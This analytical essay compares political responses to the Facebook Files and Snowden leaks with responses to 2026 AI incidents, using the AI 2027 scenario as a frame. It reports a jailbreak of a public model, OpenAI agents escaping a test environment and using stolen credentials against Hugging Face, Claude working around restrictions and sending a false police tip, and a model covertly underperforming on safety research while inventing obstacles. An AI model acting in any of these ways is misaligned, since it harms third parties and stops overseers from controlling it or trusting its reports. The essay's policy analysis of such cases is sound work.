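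Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on day 11, warning that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. The letter cited Meta's internal documents, but it also cited other companies' chatbots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers toward suicide and murder, so Meta's leak was only part of the reason for it.

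On day 28, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested chatbots that act as companions, limited children's use of them and informed parents of the risks. Lennett (2025) explained in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that companies have to answer such orders, but the FTC uses them for broad studies, not necessarily to pursue a case. The orders did not require any company to change its chatbots. By day 35, Hawley had held a hearing with bereaved parents and sent document requests to five companies, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

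The first binding action was a California law, SB 243. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025 (day 60), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (day 140). Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take breaks and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that people harmed by a violation can sue, so enforcement doesn't have to wait for a regulator.

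This law began before the leak. A state senator introduced the bill in January 2025, after a Florida mother had sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The leak came in the last weeks of the legislative session, when it could add to the pressure for an existing bill, as Haugen's testimony had in Europe. Newsom signed the bill and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter one that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

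| Step | After the Facebook Files | After the chatbot rules |
|---|---|---|
| Company's first concession | Day 14 | Before publication |
| First Senate hearing on the subject | Day 17 | By day 35 |
| State attorneys general | Day 66, an investigation | Day 11, a warning letter |
| FTC | Day 44, reported checks on an old settlement | Day 28, orders to seven companies |
| California law signed | 1 year | Day 60 |
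| California law in force | More than 4½ years, and only in part | Day 140 |
| Main federal bill introduced | 5 months | Day 75 |
| Federal statute on the subject | None in five years | None in nearly 16 months |

The Senate held its first hearing sooner in 2021 than in 2025. The attorneys general acted much faster in 2025, but they sent a letter, which takes far less preparation than an investigation and commits them to less.

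### Why officials moved faster

The document was long, but its effect came from a few sentences that anyone could understand. People had argued for weeks about the Instagram slides, disputing who had answered the survey and whether teenagers could tell what was making them unhappy. A written permission for chatbots to flirt with children needed no statistical interpretation. It also showed a decision by the company rather than a side effect that its researchers had noticed. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, made that distinction in *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). He said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but it was another matter for a company's managers to authorize grooming.

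Meta's confirmation removed any doubt about the first link, whether people would believe the leak. By calling the passages mistakes, Meta also left itself little to argue about in public. Politicians of both parties could condemn the rules without taking a side on censorship, the issue that had divided them over Section 230.

Meta would also find it harder to use the familiar Section 230 defense for what its chatbots write than for photographs a teenager posts. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that the legal questions were unsettled, but that a platform that produces troubling material differs from one that lets a user post it.

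Many officials had already taken up the subject. Senator Markey had written to Meta about chatbots and young people in September 2023, according to a later letter from the Office of Senator Markey, and Blackburn and Blumenthal had written in April 2025. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that an FTC commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had called for a study of companion chatbots before the agency began one. The attorneys general admitted in their letter that governments had been too slow to deal with social media and said they would not repeat the mistake. If they meant it, the speed of the response in 2025 was partly a delayed effect of the Facebook Files and the lawsuits that followed.

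### Why Congress did not

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the main federal bill, the GUARD Act, on 28 October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and make companies verify users' ages. Congress had not passed it or any competing chatbot bill by early December 2026, and they will all lapse when the congressional term ends in January.

The chatbot bills revived the disputes over age checks and free speech that had stalled KOSA. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper from a technology policy think tank, argued that many of the bills copied ineffective ideas from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose preferred parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Supporters of a ban can answer that few parents used the controls on Meta's headsets, where Sattizahn put adoption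 at 2% to 10%.

State action complicated the federal question. Ambrose counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in the states by August 2026 and warned of a patchwork that companies would struggle to follow. Those bills gave companies another reason to want federal preemption. In the week after the leak, Mintz's *Meta Platforms, Inc.’s AI Policies Under Investigation* (2025) described the future of preemption as murky. By June 2026 the White House was offering children's safety measures in exchange for preemption.

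A single senator can open an inquiry overnight in response to a shocking document because he needs nobody else's agreement. The FTC needed only its commissioners to agree, and California already had a bill. A federal statute must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the leaked rules did little to settle the disagreements among members of Congress.

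## Insider warnings and government action on AI in 2026

The executive branch can avoid those votes when it already has the legal power to act. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone in less than five hours. No government responded to the Facebook Files nearly as quickly. But no leak prompted the order, and after insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out that autumn, the government produced only letters, bills and demands for evidence.

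### One phone call and two models

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organizations, so they could repair their software before hackers had a comparable tool. On 9 June, the company released Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards against hacking.

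Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

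Early the next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The company argued instead, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., just over a day after Jassy's call.

The two sides still disagree about what Amazon found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, maintained that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks also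 said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and officials described the order as a last resort.

Anthropic later conceded slightly more than it had in its first account. According to Free Press Journal, the company said Fable 5 had in one instance written code to demonstrate a vulnerability. That goes beyond spotting known flaws, but it is still weak evidence of a cyber weapon.

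None of this involved a leak of internal Anthropic material. Amazon's researchers had tested a product that was on sale to the public and reported their own results. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its security concern, but Sacks and Anthropic both traced the order to the jailbreak report. According to Axios' source, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and nobody had objected.

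Jassy's call may have affected only when the government acted. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

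Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the export order, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

### Why nobody had to vote

The Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company exports sensitive technology. Under the department's rules, giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

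*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how the department could act in an afternoon. The department normally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments, but it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

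The order applied only to foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality. Breaking the order could have brought criminal penalties, so Anthropic shut the models down for everyone.

The legal argument for the order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable 5 users receive answers but never the model itself. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Its letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order covered every foreign national. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

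The government's best reply is that access can amount to a transfer, because a foreign laboratory can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had often warned about this. But with great effort, someone can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the export rules on foreign nationals in the United States still don't treat that version as the controlled code.

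A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on them by then. The order had bound Anthropic for 18 days, whether or not it was lawful. Meta could keep its business running while it fought the FTC's proposal on teenagers' data, whereas Anthropic had to comply first and argue afterwards. In *AI 2027*, the crucial decisions take weeks, so a judge might well reach such a case too late.

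### What the government got in return

A letter of 26 June let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and both models returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to DW.

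This resembles the oversight committee in *AI 2027*, in that the company consents because refusing would be worse. But the government gained no role in running Anthropic, and the order did little to restrain the company's research, since its American employees could go on developing the next model. An order aimed at customers would do much less about Agent-4, because OpenBrain uses it internally.

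OpenAI was meanwhile preparing GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who said the reason was "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says it limited the 26 June release at the government's request. About 20 partners got access at first, and a wider release followed in July.

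Part of this story did reach the press through an internal memo, which The Information, a technology news site, described. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would approve customers one by one. But the memo can't have caused the government's request, because the government had already made it when Altman wrote the memo. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month.

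The request to OpenAI counts against the theory that the June order was only a vendetta against Anthropic, since officials applied similar caution to a company with better White House relations. But they made a request to OpenAI before its launch, whereas they gave Anthropic an ultimatum three days after its launch.

Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for companies to show the government advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Just Security argued at the time that mandatory licensing would need a legal basis in an existing or new statute. The Commerce Department then used an existing statute against one company.

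The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary in name only. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also described a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the June decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute with clear standards. The complaint about standards is fair, but their absence is also partly why officials could act within a day.

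### Warnings and disclosures after June

The table lists the main warnings and published incidents of the following months, each with the next relevant publicly known government step. The last column shows whether anyone involved named the event as a reason for that step.

| Event in 2026 | Next known step | Time between them | Named as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discloses its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Days | Yes |
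| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, September | The Treasury Secretary rejects a pause | Same day | No |
| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, reported by 2 October | Twenty House Democrats write to the company, by 31 October | About four weeks | Yes |
| Anthropic reports unintended actions by Claude, 9 October | The FTC demands testimony from its executives, later in October | Under four weeks | No |
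| OpenAI reports covert underperformance, 4 November | None by early December | One month so far | – |

The quickest response followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers to get information for a task. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that lawmakers called for a kill switch in the same week.

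Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002, according to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident.

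Congressman Ted Lieu's office gives his reasons for the bill in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on his website that cites the companies' recent disclosures. It says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet for four days and that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. The companies' own evidence therefore led directly to the bill, but it has no legal force yet, and neither chamber is known to have passed it.

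### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September because he didn't want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that people might not be able to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

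Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

Coxon's company could not easily dismiss him as a disgruntled departing employee, as companies usually can, because senior people who were staying shared much of his concern. He offered a judgment but no documents, so nobody had to decide whether his evidence was genuine. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public interest in the risks of AI after his warning.

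On the day Coxon announced his departure, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios doesn't present this as a reply to Coxon, and it may not have been one, but it does show that the administration rejected pausing as a remedy. OpenBrain's staff make the same argument in *AI 2027* when they object to shelving Agent-4.

Bessent was also the official Jassy had called in June, and the government had acted on that warning within a day. Fear of China helps explain both responses. Keeping a hacking tool away from foreigners protects an American advantage, while a general slowdown might give it up. Jassy had also described a specific fault in one product, which officials could withdraw. Coxon objected to the whole AI race, which officials could not have stopped with a single letter.

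Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the main bill matching Coxon's concern, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the same month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Coxon's resignation is not known to have prompted the bill, and a bill that creates a federal department probably took longer to write than the few weeks between his resignation and its introduction.

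The bill has not passed. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the magazine Reason, argues that it would cover existing systems. Any list of precursor traits has this problem, because a timely ban must rely on traits that appear before superintelligence does. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

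### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October, a week before OpenAI publicly defended its decision, so their exact date is uncertain.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

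Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' open letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

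Both accounts could be partly true. A company can invite an evaluator in and still reasonably restrict what employees share, since some technical details would help competitors or hackers. But OpenAI has refused to give specifics, so its account is hard to check. It also isn't clear that anything was leaked, because the researchers may have had permission to share the material.

The open letter warned that the dismissals had made staff afraid to disagree about safety, and *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports this fear. Such fear could weaken the process at its first step, before outsiders have any evidence to believe. In a public radio interview the same week, Haugen said that helping whistleblowers was the best hope of reining in AI (KUAR, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope*, 2026).

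By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had sent Sam Altman a letter asking him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. They also wanted the company to keep its pause on model development until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had voluntarily stopped some of this work after the break-in. The Democrats were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas on their own, so the company was free to ignore the letter.

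### What the companies published

Anthropic released its own account of misbehavior by Claude on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

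In July, a small Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in finding and reporting this "unacceptable". The police did not have to rely on a whistleblower, but they had good reason to ask why they heard so late.

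OpenAI's report of 4 November, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, is closer to the memo in *AI 2027*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when it was helping with safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and described the work either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was not. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

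OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior. The gap had widened during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, but the company did not find the exact cause.

OpenBrain's researchers similarly suspect Agent-4 because it seems to do alignment work badly on purpose. But the weaker work that OpenAI found was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that openly refusing such tasks would arguably have been right. Its report also describes no thoughts of takeover like those OpenBrain's researchers detect. A regulator could reasonably worry that a model hid how little it was trying without concluding that it was seeking power.

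No government is known to have acted on the report in its first month. A month is short compared with the Facebook case, but in the *AI 2027* scenario, Congress issues subpoenas the same month the article about the memo appears.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News wrote in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

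The FTC began the investigation over the summer, before Coxon resigned and before the OpenAI researchers' letter and Anthropic's report, so none of these can have prompted it, even though the confirmation came within days of the letter and the report. The Hugging Face break-in is a more plausible cause, given the agency's interest in safety incidents, but the FTC is not known to have named a cause. Anthropic's report could have influenced the later demand for testimony, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

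Like the FTC's 2025 orders on companion chatbots, these demands don't require any company to change or withdraw a model.

### Does publication weaken the response?

Companies now publish some of the evidence that *AI 2027* predicts a whistleblower will leak. Officials don't have to wonder whether a company's own report is authentic, and the company can hardly deny it. Lieu used OpenAI's own disclosures to argue for his bill.

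Prompt publication helps a company in court. The states built their deception case against Meta on the gap between what it knew privately and what it said publicly, and prompt publication removes most of that gap. Publishing also lets a company choose the date and announce its remedy along with the problem, as Anthropic did when it suspended internet access. A company that publishes late loses part of this advantage, as the Philadelphia police's complaint shows.

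The content of a disclosure probably matters more than who releases it. OpenAI published both the break-in and the underperformance findings. The first prompted a bill within days, and the second is not known to have prompted anything. The break-in had a victim and resembled an ordinary crime, while the underperformance finding was a difference of six percentage points on a coding test. Meta's leaked chatbot rules, which were also easy to understand, had drawn a faster response than its survey slides. These are only a few cases, though, and officials may have had less time to respond to the November report.

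Publication also can't fully replace leaks, because the company decides what to leave out. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Without such a requirement, outsiders depend on voluntary reports, evaluators the company invites, and employees willing to risk their jobs. If companies are subpoenaed over what they disclose but face no consequences for staying silent, they will also have a reason to publish less.

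## Whether the Facebook case carries over to advanced AI

Someone who doubts *AI 2027* could use the Facebook Files against it in this way:

1. Haugen gave Congress strong evidence and members of both parties wanted to act on it, but five years later Congress had passed no statute on the harms she described.
2. A leak from an AI company would meet the same obstacles.
3. The government can't intervene without getting past those obstacles.
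4. Swift intervention after such a leak is therefore unlikely.

The Facebook case is good evidence that a leak can fail to produce a federal statute, but not that leaks achieve nothing. Haugen's documents were strong evidence that Facebook had withheld research, but much weaker evidence that Instagram had harmed teenagers. Senators wanted something done but couldn't agree on what. State attorneys general, however, used the documents to begin the investigation that led to Meta's court-enforced settlement.

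KOSA stalled over the choice of remedy, free speech, state laws and Senate time, and most of these obstacles carry over to advanced AI. Lawmakers already disagree about whether to ban superintelligence or only require a kill switch, the White House wants to override state AI laws, and one senator can still use up days of floor time.

An AI insider may also have less legal protection than Haugen did. Her lawyers could present each finding as evidence that Facebook had made false statements to investors, which was already illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the dangers that AI researchers fear are not yet illegal. Their main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI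 in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. California has since passed SB 53, which protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company, but it doesn't cover leaks to the press.

The argument is weakest in claiming that the government can't act without overcoming the obstacles that stopped Congress. The Commerce Department didn't need a vote when it ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026, and in *AI 2027* the White House only has to amend a contract. The sceptic therefore needs evidence that a President would also be slow or unwilling to act, and Edward Snowden's leak provides some.

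### Snowden and the President's powers

Snowden worked as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published the first article based on documents he had copied. It revealed a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A secret court had accepted that practically everyone's phone records were relevant.

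| Date | Days since first article | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2013 | 65 | President Obama announces an outside review of surveillance |
| 16 December 2013 | 194 | A federal judge in Washington finds the phone program probably unconstitutional, but suspends his own order during the appeal |
| 18 December 2013 | 196 | The White House publishes the review group's 46 recommendations |
| 27 December 2013 | 205 | A federal judge in New York upholds the program |
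| 17 January 2014 | 226 | Obama announces limits on searches of the records |
| 18 November 2014 | 531 | A reform bill falls two votes short of the 60 it needs in the Senate |
| 7 May 2015 | 701 | An appeals court in New York rules that Section 215 never authorized the program |
| 2 June 2015 | 727 | Obama signs the USA FREEDOM Act |
| 29 November 2015 | 907 | The NSA's bulk collection of phone records ends |

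Obama's limits on NSA phone searches are the best support for the national security objection. NSA analysts used to start from a suspect's number and follow calls three steps out, to contacts of contacts of contacts. 501 days before Congress passed anything, Obama cut this to two steps and, except in emergencies, required a court to approve each starting number. If everyone called 100 different people, the change would cut one search from about a million people to about 10,000.

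But he took more than seven months to restrict the agency, even though he commanded it and no company could sue him over the restrictions. The delay was partly because the government was defending its own program. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, already knew about the phone records and publicly defended the collection the day after the first article. Officials who rely on OpenBrain for cyber operations would be in a similar position, since acting on the leak would mean giving up something they use.

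Under the USA FREEDOM Act, the phone companies kept the records, and the government had to ask a court for those connected to a particular person, account or device. The act also let the secret court appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy, and required the government to publish the court's important opinions or summaries of them. But it left alone Section 702 of the surveillance law, under which the NSA collected foreigners' emails from American internet companies through PRISM, another of Snowden's most famous disclosures.

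Congress might not have passed even this much without a deadline. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, and it did lapse for about a day. If Congress did nothing, the NSA would lose the power, so supporters of surveillance had a reason to accept a compromise. The bill passed 338–88 in the House and 67–32 in the Senate. KOSA's opponents have no such reason, because the platforms carry on as before if Congress does nothing. Opponents of most AI bills would be in the same position.

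The order against Anthropic took about a day and Obama's limits took 226 days, although both Presidents had the legal power to act at once. In June 2026 officials thought they were keeping a weapon away from foreigners, while acting on Snowden's documents meant giving up one of the government's own. A memo like OpenBrain's would give officials a reason to act quickly, because it describes a system that may be escaping American control, but also a reason to wait, because acting would mean setting aside the government's best asset in a race with China.

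### Other ways in which AI is different

Officials may know a good deal about the AI system before anyone leaks anything. That would save them the weeks they might otherwise spend checking whether the documents are real, but they would also learn less from the leak. Officials who had heard the warnings and let the work continue, as Feinstein had with the phone records, would have a reason to play down the evidence.

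Members of Congress have a personal reason to act on advanced AI, since an uncontrolled AI could kill them too. But a danger that everyone shares equally can end up with fewer determined advocates than one that has already ruined a few thousand families. KOSA stayed alive for years largely because bereaved parents kept coming to Washington, and an AI takeover would leave no bereaved parents to do the same until it was too late to legislate.

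Free-speech law, which did much to stall KOSA and California's design code, is probably less of an obstacle here, though it remains one. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that export rules on an encryption program restricted its author's speech, because programmers communicate ideas in source code, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. An AI company could use similar reasoning against a ban on publishing a model, or against rules on what a chatbot may say. But OpenBrain is running Agent-4 in its own datacenters to do research, not publishing it, and an order to stop looks much more like shutting down a dangerous machine than like censorship.

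The evidence would be harder to understand, however. Any parent can understand a slide that reads "we make body image issues worse", whatever the flaws in the research behind it. OpenBrain's memo depends on noise experiments that even the company's own experts disagree about how to interpret, and a senator's staff would hear both interpretations. Treasury Secretary Bessent's reply, that China wouldn't pause, fits in one sentence and requires no technical background.

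### Windows, disasters and fading attention

Political scientists have studied for decades why governments act on some warnings and not others, and three of their explanations fit different parts of this story.

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three things develop more or less separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists refine, and politics, meaning elections and the public mood. Change becomes likely when someone can join all three, an opportunity Kingdon called a policy window. Some windows open unexpectedly after a crisis, and others open on schedule, for instance when a law is about to expire. Advocates without a proposal ready usually miss them.

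Haugen's leak drew Congress's attention to a problem and created a favorable mood for action, but lawmakers were still arguing over the proposal five years later. Europe already had proposals when she leaked the documents, and California already had a bill on companion chatbots when Meta's chatbot rules leaked. The scheduled expiry of Section 215 gave Snowden's supporters a window for reform. On this account, Congress should be better prepared for the next leak from an AI company than it was for Haugen's, because members have already written bills on kill switches and superintelligence. But the account is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because a historian can nearly always find a window that explains a law once it has passed.

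In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare, harmful or revealing the possibility of greater harm, concentrated in a particular place or group, and known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their political effect depended heavily on whether organized groups were ready to use them. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for about 14 years before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

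The Facebook Files fit this definition badly because the harm was gradual and spread across millions of homes. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits much better, which may be why two House members had a bill within days. OpenBrain's memo falls in between. It reveals the possibility of a greater harm, but no accident has happened, and officials know more than the public beforehand. Birkland's work suggests that an accident would move Congress more than a memo would, though even the law that followed the Exxon Valdez spill took 17 months.

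*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on the environmental movement by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public attention to a problem rises and fades. At first only experts worry about the problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution. When people learn what they would have to give up to solve it, they lose interest and move on to something else. Downs thought this was most likely when a minority suffers from the problem, a majority or a powerful group benefits from its causes, and the subject isn't exciting enough to stay in the news. He added that agencies and programs set up during the alarm often keep working after it fades.

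That last point describes the state attorneys general very well. They opened their investigation while the public was still alarmed and continued it for years afterwards. Fading attention matters much less in the *AI 2027* forecast, which gives the government only weeks to act, because the public would still be alarmed when officials decided. If they didn't decide then, the matter would pass to slower bodies like the attorneys general, and the forecast leaves no time for them to act.

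### The dispute over warning shots

Since well before the events of 2026, writers on AI safety have had a similar disagreement about whether a "warning shot" would change what governments do. A warning shot is an event that publicly reveals that AI is dangerous without causing a catastrophe.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best-known sceptical answer. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he argued that COVID-19 was a warning about worse biological disasters, yet governments still did far less than they needed to do to prevent one. He inferred that a smaller AI incident wouldn't make governments competent about AI, since a disease that killed millions hadn't made them competent about biology.

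He considered two replies. One is that he may have misjudged what AI would require of governments. This seems a good point, because preventing pandemics takes laboratories, vaccines and cooperation among many countries, while stopping a particular AI model may take one order to one company. The other is that governments respond better when more senior officials give them sensible advice. OpenBrain has the attention of senior officials, but so do the people who want to keep going.

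The response to COVID-19 is also evidence against Soares. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, and two weeks later he signed a relief law worth about $2 trillion, which the Senate had passed 96–0. So Congress can act within weeks if members believe the disaster is already happening. But governments neglected the next pandemic. If the same holds for AI, the government's response depends largely on whether officials see Agent-4 as a disaster already under way or one that is only forecast, and the memo's circumstantial evidence makes it look like a forecast.

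*Warning shots for AI existential risk* tries to specify which events would work as warning shots. They should come early enough for a response, make a strong impression, happen too suddenly for people to get used to them, and be unexpected, since people have no reason to change their minds over something they all predicted. OpenBrain's leak is sudden and shocks the public. It is less surprising to officials, who have been planning since August for an AI that goes rogue. Whether it comes early enough depends on the scenario's ending.

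Another view is that a warning event has little effect on people who haven't already thought about the risk. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares a prepared mind to a row of dominoes that a shock can knock over. When ChatGPT appeared, people who had already thought about what AI progress would mean changed their plans, while others just saw an impressive chatbot. According to the essay, several earlier warnings failed because even experts couldn't agree on what was happening. A reader's comment on the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who said that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot comes before anything terrible has happened, so a company can always call it a minor bug that it has since fixed. The fictional company OpenBrain does almost exactly this in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

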